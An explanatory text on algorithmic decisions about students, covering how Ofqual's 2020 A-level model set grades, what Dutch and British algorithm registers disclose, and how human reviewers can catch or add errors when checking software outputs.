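### How England's 2020 model set a grade

Even an extensive assessment can leave individual students unprotected. In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of COVID-19. Ministers directed Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to that of previous years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on results day, explains how the regulator did this and covers 718,276 grades at A level, the exams on which universities base most of their offers.

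Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual wanted the rankings because teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. Earlier research had found that about half of predicted grades were right, a third too high and a sixth too low. In 2020, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

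For larger classes, the model therefore ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rank order. Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students in one subject:

1. Over the previous three years, 74.2% of the school's students in the subject had achieved a C or better.
2. This year's group had done better in the exams that students take at 16. On national patterns, 68.1% of them would get a C or better, compared with 62.6% of the earlier groups, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.
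3. Some students had no earlier results on record, so the model scaled the difference by the lowest share with records, 89%. That left 4.9 points, for a prediction of 79.1%.
4. After doing the same for every grade, the model matched the predictions to the rank order. The top 3 students got an A*, the top 28 got at least a C, and the student ranked 35th got a U, which is a fail.
5. Exam boards converted these positions into marks and set national grade boundaries, which could move students close to a boundary up or down.

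The predicted share of students at or above a grade was *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*), where *c* is the school's past share, *q* and *p* are the national predictions for this year's and earlier students, and *r* is the share of students with records.

The provisional fail arose because 4 of the school's 89 past students had failed. If the teachers had predicted a C for the last student, the calculation would have been the same. Two members of staff had to sign off the grades, but they did so before the model ran, so they could not catch its errors.

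Past results are a poor guide to grades in small classes, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight there. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of that year's entry and the number of past students, which stays low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was 15 or more, Ofqual used only the statistics, and in between it combined the two. A class of 8 with 24 past students has a harmonic mean of 12, so its teachers' grades had a weight of 30%. A class of 10 with 30 past students has a mean of 15, so its teachers' grades had no weight.

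### What Ofqual tested and what it accepted

Ofqual compared 11 models, mainly by using earlier data to predict the 2019 grades and checking the predictions against the real ones. The model it chose was consistently among the most accurate. Ofqual also checked whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, poorer pupils, ethnic minority pupils or pupils with special educational needs, and found mostly very small effects. This check covered five subjects at GCSE (exams taken at 16) and three at A level. A later analysis of the 2020 A-level results found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

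Ofqual aimed to avoid widening existing gaps between groups. It accepted that using past results would preserve those gaps. It also accepted rankings from teachers who had received no common training, because schools had closed and there was no time to provide it.

The advantage for small classes was another risk that Ofqual knowingly accepted. It could have kept national results steady by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided that those students should not get lower grades because grades elsewhere were generous. Ofqual estimated by simulation that the exception would add 0.89 percentage points to the share of A-level grades at A or above. The share actually rose by 2.4 points from 2019, probably in part because of other decisions in students' favour.

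The increase varied widely by subject and type of school. In music, where 69% of schools had small cohorts, the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 points. In maths, where only 9% of schools had small cohorts, it rose by 0.8 points. Independent schools gained 4.7 points, while sixth-form and further education colleges gained 0.3. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, so the exception probably explains part of that gap.

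### Why national accuracy did not protect individuals

In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model's predictions for 2019 were within one grade for more than 90% of students. This measure counts a prediction as accurate even if a student who needed an A for a university place got a B. The calculation also assumes that schools ranked their students correctly. It leaves out schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject, although the statistics still had a weight of 70% in the class of 8 described above.

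The model could also predict a school's results well and still be wrong about a particular student. Suppose nobody in a large class had achieved an A* in recent years, and this year's students had earlier results similar to those of previous classes. The model would predict no A*s, so the best student would normally get an A at most, however good her work was.

Ofqual lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. It emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers'. But 3.5%, about 25,000 grades, were at least two grades lower. Because most students took three A levels, the share of students with at least one lowered grade was probably higher than 39.1%.

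The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading in all four UK countries, found that regulators had mostly checked results in aggregate. Little human review of individual grades took place before results day, because regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. According to the review, it was predictable that large differences from teachers' grades would cause concern, and quality assurance should explore such cases.

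Reviewing the 25,000 largest reductions at 10 minutes each would have taken about 4,200 hours, or 120 people working for a week. That would have been a large job, but possible for a national exam system. The review would not have covered the roughly 256,000 results that were lowered by one grade. Reviewers would also have needed students' earlier work and permission to depart from the school's predicted grade distribution.

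### Appeals, withdrawal and Ofqual's defence

Appeals were a weak substitute for this review. Students could appeal only through their school, and could not challenge the teachers' judgement of their grade or rank. A school could appeal if somebody had used the wrong data or applied the procedure incorrectly, but not because it disagreed with the model. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also let schools argue that past results were a poor guide to that year's students. Even a successful appeal might come too late, since universities began confirming places on results day.

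On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. Ofqual was falling back on teachers' grades whose combined effect it had called "implausibly high" only days earlier.

Ofqual had argued that using teachers' grades unadjusted would also have been unfair, because some schools graded more generously than others. It said that the model's accuracy was similar to the consistency of normal exam marking, that it had made design decisions in students' favour where possible, and that dissatisfied students could sit an exam in the autumn.

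The comparison with marking is limited because it depends on correct rank orders, and because in a normal year a student can ask someone to look at the exam paper again. An autumn exam would not restore a university place lost in August. But Ofqual was right about the unfairness between schools, and withdrawing the model did not remove it. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. Students whose teachers had been stricter now had to compete with students who had received those grades.

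## Telling students and staff what the algorithm does and what can go wrong

Ofqual published its detailed account of the 2020 grading model only on results day, when students who spotted a problem could do little about it. Students can often notice a wrong output because they know which exams they took and where they live, but they need to learn what information the software uses while there is still time to correct a mistake. Staff need a different description, because they see hundreds of outputs and have to decide which ones to doubt.

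### What a student needs and what a reviewer needs

A student needs to know what the software is for, which data it uses, what an error would do to them and how to object. The legal duty to inform sets a minimum, and a notice can meet it without helping anyone find a mistake. At the college with the maths placement software, a more useful notice (invented here) might be:

> A computer program has suggested the foundation maths class for you. This class takes one term longer than the standard class. The program used your school maths grade, which we have as a 5, and your test score of 14 out of 30. It did not use your schoolwork. If the grade is wrong, or something went wrong during the test, you may be in the wrong class. You can email the maths office by 5 September to ask for a review. A tutor who can change your class will look at your schoolwork and reply within three working days.

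As with Marta's science points, the figure itself is the most useful part, because a student who got a 7 will see the mistake at once.

According to the Algorithm Register, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, writes to debtors before their repayment period begins to tell them which partner it has on record and for which year it will request that partner's income. Debtors can then send further information about their income, household or partner.

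Reviewers need the error rate for each type of recommendation, because an overall rate can mislead them. A tutor who hears that the college's trial found 6 wrong recommendations in 100 may check recommendations less carefully. But suppose the software had recommended the foundation class in 20 of the 100 cases, and 5 of the 6 errors were among those 20. Then a quarter of the foundation recommendations were wrong, compared with 1 in 80 of the others.

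In a year with 1,000 students, that would mean about 50 errors among 200 foundation recommendations and 10 among the other 800. At 15 minutes each, tutors could read the 200 foundation files in 50 hours and might catch the 50 errors. Reading 200 files chosen at random would take just as long, but those files would contain only 12 errors on average. The trial is small, so the true error rate for foundation recommendations could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half, and the college should tell its tutors that too.

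Known failures are most useful to staff when described as things to look for in a student's file. A tutor can act on the warning "foreign grades sometimes appear as blank" but not on "may be less accurate for some groups." Tutors also need to know whether they can move a student on their own authority, until what date, and who can stop the software. Otherwise a tutor who finds five blank foreign grades in one morning will probably correct the five files without trying to have the software stopped.

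### What the Dutch and British registers ask for

Two governments publish standard descriptions of the algorithms they use. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *About algorithms* page is written for citizens, advocates, experts and journalists, and advises anyone who thinks something is wrong with an algorithm to contact the organisation that manages it. Entries in the register have fields for purpose, data and technical design, and separate fields for "Human intervention" and "Risk management". Keeping these last two separate helps readers see whether an organisation has any safeguard besides human intervention.

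The British equivalent is the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Its first tier is a short description for the general public. The second tier gives journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies more detail, including how staff review outputs, what training they get, how people can appeal, how well the tool performs and what the risks are. The Dutch entries discussed here have no separate field for appeals or performance.

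Few real records offer as much as the fictional one in the British guidance, which covers a council that allocates about 3,000 school places a year. The council counts how often staff override the software and how many appeals succeed. Because the software may misjudge a child's journey to school, families can look up its travel time estimates before they apply and query them before the council allocates places.

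A government team checks each British record only for plain language and completeness before publication. The team does not assess the tool itself, so a published record is not evidence that the tool works.

### Three tools and their entries

When a debt to DUO is about to become too old to enforce and DUO has no address for the debtor, it can publish the person's name and debt in the Government Gazette. The Algorithm Register's *Public service* entry, last changed in June 2026, describes the fixed rules that produce a monthly shortlist. Staff look at further records, such as the debtor's income, and decide whether to publish. At least two people must be involved. Because DUO cannot write to the debtor, this check is the last chance to stop a wrong notice.

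An outsider cannot tell from the entry how often staff reject someone on the shortlist. If DUO published 190 names in a year, staff might have rejected 10 people from a shortlist of 200 or 310 from a shortlist of 500. The "Risk management" field mostly repeats that staff decide, and lists no possible causes of errors in the shortlist, such as an outdated payment record.

Other parts of the entry are hard to interpret. DUO writes that the algorithm identifies the debtors with the greatest financial impact on DUO and the state, but the technical description mentions only the time limit on the claim. A reader cannot tell whether a large debt makes publication more likely. In the English version, a machine translation, staff also consider whether a debtor is "currently undergoing treatment". That could mean medical care, debt counselling or an open file, so a former international student would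 not know which documents to send.

The second tool scores schools rather than students. Each year the Dutch Education Inspectorate gives every school, programme and school board a risk score based on data such as learning outcomes, staffing, finances and complaints. According to the Algorithm Register's *Performance monitor* entry, staff examine institutions with high scores by hand, and can also examine a low-scoring institution that worries them. A mistake affects students indirectly, because a failing school with a low risk score may go another year without a visit.

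The Inspectorate tests the scores each year by checking whether high-scoring schools were more likely to be judged unsatisfactory the following year. It acknowledges that inspectors investigate those schools more often and so find more problems there, which weakens the test. Since September 2023 it has therefore also visited randomly selected institutions, so that it does not focus only on those with high scores.

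A made-up example shows how much difference random visits can make. Of 1,000 schools, 100 get a high score, and inspectors visit all 100 and find 30 failing. If they visit no other schools, every failing school they know of had a high score, so the monitor seems to have missed none. If they also visit 50 of the other 900 at random and find 2 failing, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 36 failing schools, more than it found. With so few visits, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 120, so the Inspectorate would need to combine several years of random visits to get a reliable figure.

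The third tool makes decisions without staff in most cases. England's Student Loans Company uses a rules engine, software that applies a large set of fixed rules, to decide who can borrow for further education fees. The volume is about 65,000 applications a year, according to *Advanced Learning Loans Assessment Rules*, the company's September 2025 record in the British register. Staff handle applications with missing or inadequate evidence. If an applicant fails an eligibility rule, such as an age limit, the software refuses the loan without staff seeing the application.

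The company tests whether the rules produce the expected outputs, but these tests cannot catch errors in an applicant's data. Staff type in the 9–10% of applications that arrive on paper, about 6,000 a year. If typing errors in the date of birth put 1 in 200 of those applicants over an age limit, the software would refuse 30 eligible people a year. They could appeal to a person, but appeals take more than 40 days on average. Someone who appealed on 20 August would typically wait until at least 29 September, when many courses have already begun.

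The company deserves credit for publishing the delay, since applicants can plan around it. Its account of the risks is much weaker. The British guidance suggests considering risks including those from the data, the way staff use the tool, and the tool's outputs and decisions. The company discusses only data security, and it probably copied the text from another record, because it refers to its "post-graduate assessment platform", which is a different service.

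An outsider could show some of the claims in these entries to be false but has to take others on trust.

| Tool | Claims an outsider could check | Assurances | Missing figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUO's debtor notices | DUO publishes names and debts in the Government Gazette | DUO continuously evaluates the results | Size of the shortlist, names that staff rejected, wrong notices |
| Performance Monitor | Random visits began in September 2023 | The Inspectorate tries to adjust the scores if they predict poorly | Results of the yearly tests, failing schools found at random |
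| Loan rules | Eligibility rules match government policy; appeals take 40 days or more | Testing is rigorous; the data are complete and representative | Wrong refusals, overrides, successful appeals |

The Inspectorate describes its yearly test, so a journalist or a school can check its claim by asking for the result, even if the Inspectorate has not published it. Nobody can make a similarly precise request about DUO's continuous evaluation.

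### Rewriting an assurance as a testable statement

Some risk statements would fit almost any software. The Algorithm Register's *Signal College / University* entry concerns a Dutch foundation that tells municipalities when somebody on social assistance enrols in higher education. Under "Risk management", the foundation writes that privacy is a major concern, so it periodically checks for risks and ways to address them. It also claims that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a person would, but gives no figures. It repeats this claim word for word in the register's entry for a similar check on study grants.

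The technical part of the College / University entry points to more specific risks. The match depends on enrolment start and end dates, and one code means that nobody knows whether the course is full-time or part-time. A municipality might cut the benefit of somebody who has left a course, or who studies one evening a week. A testable risk statement could address the first of these errors:

> *This illustration uses invented figures.* The match can list a course that somebody has already left. In March 2026 we compared 200 randomly chosen signals with the colleges' own records, and 9 were wrong. Municipalities must therefore speak to the person before changing a benefit. We repeat the comparison every March and publish the result here. If more than 12 of 200 signals are wrong, the head of data services stops sending signals until we find the cause.

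A researcher could now ask for the March comparison, and someone whose benefit was stopped without a conversation could point to the rule that was broken. The foundation would also notice if the error rate rose.

DUO tells students some of what can go wrong with its tuition fee indication. In the Algorithm Register, it warns that the indication may be based on incomplete data because the population register may lack information DUO needs. If a student can show that their data was incomplete, the university or college can depart from the indication. DUO does not estimate how often records are incomplete, but the student at least knows which error to look for, what to prove and whom to ask.

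### How complete the registers are

The Dutch interior ministry told parliament that the Dutch algorithm register contained 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, up from 675 at the start of the year (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). Nobody knows how many it should contain. In *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), the transparency group Open State estimated that public bodies had 16,000 "impactful" algorithms, the register's term for those with significant consequences for people. It reached this figure by multiplying 1,600 public bodies by an average of ten algorithms each. The register then listed 286, less than 2% of the estimated total. The estimate is rough, but even if the true total were only 4,000, the register would have covered about 7%.

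Central government has made progress since then. Ministries had registered 160 impactful algorithms, up from 89 a year earlier, according to Rijksoverheid's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, an annual report on government operations. The interior ministry has also commissioned an audit of the entries' quality, including how readable they are and how many fields are filled in. Open State had complained that organisations could tick a box to say they had done an impact assessment, but the register did not include the assessment itself.

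The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) started with one entry, for the Performance Monitor. In May 2025 it reported five entries and planned to register all its impactful algorithms by 1 July 2026 (Ministerie van OCW, 2025). DUO changed at least four entries in the last eight days of June 2026, so the deadline probably had some effect.

The ministry had earlier counted more than 100 impactful algorithms. In an internal note, *Plannings- en voortgangsbrief OCW over vulling van het rijksbrede Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van OCW, 2025), officials expected to publish fewer, because many of DUO's algorithms only translate the law into software and have no further effect on the outcome. This is a poor reason to leave them out, because the British loan rules are also policy translated into software, and a wrong date can still lead to an eligible person being refused.

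Officials also worried about the cost, since the government had provided no extra money for registration. The British guidance estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once a team has the information. At that rate, one person would need about ten weeks to write 100 records. Finding out how often each tool is wrong would take longer, which may be one reason error rates are often missing.

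The British register is smaller, with 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Central government must publish records, and the team was extending this requirement to more of the public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

Neither country requires universities to publish in its register. The British guidance only encourages the wider public sector to do so. The Dutch register has no statutory basis, and in September 2025 the interior ministry did not yet see a need for one. Ministries' targets cover their own organisations. University entries appear to be rare, if there are any, so a student who finds no entry for an admissions algorithm cannot conclude that the university has none. Until the AI Act's registration duty starts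 in December 2027, public universities in the EU can describe their algorithms on their own websites, as Virginia Tech did with its essay scoring.

Dutch universities face demands to explain how they select students, whether or not they use software. Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wants institutions to better explain selection procedures* (2025) reported that the explanation has to be public so that participation bodies, which represent students and staff, can give proper advice. Such an explanation could naturally include how an admissions algorithm is used.

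### Does publication help people to cheat?

Public bodies often withhold details of their algorithms because they fear that people will use this information to avoid detection. Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused* (2023) reported that DUO would share only the general scope and purpose of its grant check, not exactly how it worked. The Dutch register exempts algorithms if publication would encourage abuse. The British guidance warns that a fraudster might change their behaviour to avoid triggering an alert.

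This risk is more serious when people can easily fake what the software measures. A student would probably not have switched to a different course to avoid DUO's discontinued grant check, but one who planned to register at a false address could have lowered their risk score by choosing an address farther from their parents. If an exam monitor flagged students who looked away for ten seconds, a student who knew the limit could cheat without being flagged by looking away for nine seconds at a time.

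Keeping an algorithm's criteria secret can also delay the discovery of unequal effects. DUO initially said that origin played no role in its checks because the algorithm did not contain that information. If the criteria had been public, student groups could have asked which students tend to live near their parents, and might have found the rule's unequal effect years earlier.

An institution can publish most of what matters without helping cheats. Knowing that 70% of flagged students turned out to be innocent, or that each flagged student will see the evidence and can respond to it, does not help anyone avoid a flag. The British guidance advises public bodies to limit technical detail where necessary, and to black out individual fields rather than withhold a whole record. According to the education ministry's note, DUO intends to publish what it safely can about exempt algorithms too, once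 it has registered the impactful ones.

Random checks can show whether publishing the criteria increases cheating. Suppose an agency investigates 200 randomly chosen grants a year. If it finds 4 cases of fraud the year before publication and 5 the year after, it has little reason to make the criteria secret again. If it finds 12 the year after, people may be gaming the criteria, and the agency should consider changing them or publishing less.

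### Do students read the notices?

There is little evidence that algorithm registers help students find information or correct errors. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) studied how actual and potential users experience the Dutch register. The study was qualitative, so it could identify what confuses people but not measure what share of students look up an entry or correct an error as a result. In May 2025, the team behind Britain's algorithm records still planned to assess whether the records were achieving their purpose.

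Many people have no reason to look up an algorithm because they don't know one was used. The Dutch government's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) reports that the agencies researchers questioned do not mention in their decisions that software helped select the case, although some are working on this. A student who receives such a decision would have to guess that an algorithm was involved before searching for it. The Dutch data protection authority has advised that people should be able to know about the selection when a decision follows from it.

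Those who do look may not understand what they find. In a December 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government conceded that much of its communication with citizens is not understandable. It has drafted a law that would require public bodies to explain their decisions clearly, and it helps them test texts on the intended readers. A college could test its notice by giving it to ten students and asking each what they would do if their grade were wrong.

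A public register entry can also help students who never read it, if a journalist or a students' union does. But neither can see that an individual student's grade is missing, so the entry cannot replace a personal letter.

A college could measure how many more errors students report when a letter shows them their own data. It might randomly choose 1,000 students to receive a general statement about the software and another 1,000 to receive the personal letter. Suppose a check of the files finds that about 40 students in each group have a wrong grade on record. If 3 students in the first group report the error and 22 in the second do, the personal letter is clearly worth sending. The other 18 or so students in the second group would still depend on a reviewer to notice the mistake.

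## Giving reviewers the means to disagree

A reviewer who looks for wrong outputs will also overturn some correct ones, so adding a reviewer can increase the number of students who receive a wrong decision. The result depends on how accurate the tool is and on whether the reviewer has independent evidence, time, practice with real errors, and freedom to disagree. Most research on these conditions comes from medicine, child protection, social services and recruitment. A college can use this research to decide what to try, but its tutors may not behave like radiologists or social workers.

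### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. Reviewers catch 30% of the 100 errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the 900 correct recommendations. They remove 30 errors and add 45, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 115. Errors rise even though these reviewers are six times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, because there are nine times as many correct recommendations.

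For any such tool, let *a* be its accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. In *N* cases, reviewers remove *Nc*(1 − *a*) errors and add *Nwa*. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *wa*. Dividing both sides by *w*(1 − *a*) gives the break-even condition:

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

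The same reviewers would have very different effects on tools of different accuracy:

| Tool's accuracy | Errors removed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | *c*/*w* needed | Reviewers' *c*/*w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 9 | 6 |
| 95% | 15 | 48 | 19 | 6 |
| 99% | 3 | 50 | 99 | 6 |

Accuracy can also vary within one tool. At the college with the maths placement software, about 50 of the 200 foundation recommendations were wrong, but only 10 of the 800 standard ones. At the catch and override rates above, tutors would remove 15 errors from the foundation group and add 7 or 8, while in the standard group they would remove 3 and add about 40. The college should therefore send tutors the foundation files and review a standard placement only when there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a missing grade or a student's complaint.

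Experts can also fall short of the break-even condition. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answers with citations and could revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

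However, the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). The first rate was just over 3 times the second, but with a tool this accurate it must be more than 7 times the second for review to improve on the tool's answers. So the physicians did better with the AI's help, but their final answers were less accurate than the AI's own.

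Some evidence comes from education, though it concerns teaching videos rather than students. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had falsified. The raters disagreed with 44% of the false ratings and 10% of the sound ones. At those rates, reviewers who overturned every decision they disagreed with would improve on a yes-or-no tool only if it was less than about 81% accurate. The raters caught 55% of false ratings that were four points out on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those that were two points out. The study included only 26 false ratings, so these percentages are rough.

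### Evidence that the algorithm did not use

Green argues against oversight rules on the grounds that people usually override algorithms badly. Of the 41 policies he reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. His evidence comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. In London, for example, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

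The best-known exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the score they saw was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with scores in that range.

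Staff were probably right to be suspicious. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of other families with scores in the same range. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study is more informative about a fault in a mostly sound tool than about a bad tool.

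The hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could open the county's own records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the effects of these advantages, but a college can at least give tutors the student's account and the original documents.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another child protection agency that supports this. Teams of social workers had access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families. They could ignore the score, and they had the new allegation as well as the past records on which the score was based. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Simulations suggested that the teams did better with the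 score than the algorithm would have done alone. Part of the benefit may have come from having about five people discuss each case, which few admissions offices would have the staff to do.

Reviewers did much worse in an experiment that gave them almost no new information. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group had no AI, another received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

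Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those without AI slightly favoured women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality, because participants partly overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The discriminatory AI had every fact about the applicants that participants saw, and the fair AI had all of them except gender and nationality. Giving reviewers more information therefore helps only if it is relevant to the decision. A placement tutor needs to see a student's schoolwork, but not a photograph or place of birth.

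In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put caseworkers in a similar position. They asked 125 caseworkers who help people claim food assistance in Los Angeles to answer 45 difficult questions about the rules without looking anything up. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right, and those with a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate got 76%. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65%. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by two-thirds. Because they couldn't check the rules, caseworkers had no good way to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one.

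Software can also help by finding evidence instead of giving a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked whether statements were true became more accurate when they saw search results and quoted evidence. Seeing the AI's judgement and its confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking court claims that the defendant had not answered. The assistant raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and cut checking time by over a quarter.

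For the maths placements, the equivalent would be a screen where the reviewer can open the student's school certificate, test answers and two pieces of marked work. The college would have to collect that work from 1,000 students, or only from the 200 with a foundation recommendation. Asking only the 200 is less work, but some of them will not have kept their marked work, and the college would need another way to assess them, such as a short interview.

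### Judging before or after seeing the output

A tutor who places a student before seeing the recommendation cannot be influenced by it. Green considers this one of the more promising ways to improve review. Seeing the recommendation first can lead to serious errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

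Reviewers who judge first can still give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, as some physicians did in a study by Chanda and colleagues. When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if none of the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23 cases) if at least one did. Judging first can also make people stubborn. The physicians rejected the AI's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own first answer was wrong.

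The order may matter less in some kinds of work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

The main drawback of judging first is that reviewers have to read every file in full. Reading the 200 foundation files would take 50 hours, but tutors would need most of that time anyway to verify the recommendations properly. The college could then send a second tutor only the files where the first tutor and the software disagree. If there were 45 such files, the second reading would take about 11 hours. Where staff have time to read only a small share of the files, they could judge first in a random sample and use the results to estimate how much the recommendation sways them in the rest.

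### What to put on the screen

A reviewer can see from a score how close a case was to the cut-off, but a score can suggest more precision than the tool has. A category such as "foundation" avoids false precision but hides that a student missed the standard class by one point. The Allegheny tool displayed both a score and, for the highest-risk families, a "mandatory" label, so its results cannot show which is better. A reasonable compromise is to show the category and add a note when the score is within the tool's usual margin of error of the cut-off.

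Reviewers also often ask for the software's reasons. These can help a reviewer find a specific mistake, as "science: 0 of 12" did in Marta's case, but only if the reviewer has something to compare them with. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust algorithms more even when the algorithms were wrong. *AI Consilium* reports that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not undo this effect.

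Another option is to show reviewers arguments on both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose the correct legal category when reporting illegal posts on a simulated social network. When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments for and against several categories chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a single recommendation and its rationale. When the AI was right, people who saw the single recommendation did slightly better (87% correct against 82%), though that difference could be chance. People who saw the arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per report compared with 204.

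On these figures, showing reviewers arguments for both classes would lead to more correct decisions than showing a single recommendation only if the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. This approach might therefore suit the foundation recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong, but not the standard ones.

### Time and workload

Time pressure may make reviewers' mistakes worse without making them more common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that in about 7% of cases, pathologists followed the AI into an error they would probably not have made alone. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but the pathologists' judgements moved further towards the AI's wrong output. The study had few such cases, so it could have missed an increase in frequency.

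A quick check can be worse than none, as a made-up example shows. Suppose tutors spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 foundation files, catch 60% of the 50 errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the 150 correct recommendations. In 50 hours, they remove 30 errors and add about 8. Suppose instead they spend 4 minutes per file, catch 20% of the errors and wrongly overturn 8% of the correct recommendations. They then remove 10 errors and add 12, so about 13 hours of checking makes placements slightly worse. If the college has only 13 hours, tutors should spend 15 minutes each on about 50 files, starting with those nearest the cut-off or with missing data.

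The college should set the time per file by timing a trial. It can ask three tutors to verify ten files each, opening every document, and plan around the slower files as well as the average. If the total time needed exceeds the hours available, it can start earlier, review fewer kinds of output or stop using the tool for some students. Raising the hourly target instead would cut each check from 15 minutes back to 4.

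### Training on real errors

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases where the output is known to be wrong. For the maths software, the college could take 40 old foundation files, 10 of them with recommendations that later proved wrong, and ask tutors to decide each one before they are told whether the recommendation was right. The exercise has to include correct recommendations, or tutors will learn to object every time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise says that tests of people who use AI need to measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

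The share of wrong cases in the training files also matters. A quarter would be wrong, about the same share as among real foundation recommendations. Tutors who became just as suspicious of the standard recommendations, of which only 1 in 80 is wrong, would do more harm than good.

This training takes a lot of time. At 15 minutes per file, a tutor would need 10 hours for 40 files, as long as each of five tutors would spend reviewing the real foundation files. Twelve files, three of them with errors, would take 3 hours. That is enough to show tutors what errors look like, but not to establish whether an individual tutor is good at catching them. The college would also need new examples whenever an update changed the kinds of error the software makes.

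Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but Green cites evidence that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A college could tell tutors each January how the students they moved had done in the autumn exams. It should also report on the students they left in place, because tutors who hear only about their overrides won't learn which errors they missed.

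### Authority and a record of reasons

Institutions often make it harder to reject an output than to accept it. The Allegheny hotline required a supervisor's approval before staff could decline to investigate a family with the "mandatory" label. Staff still overrode the label, investigating only 66% of labelled families, but they investigated 57% of those labelled by mistake. Requiring a supervisor's approval may be justified when a wrong override could leave a child in danger. It is harder to justify for a maths placement that a tutor can reverse in the second week.

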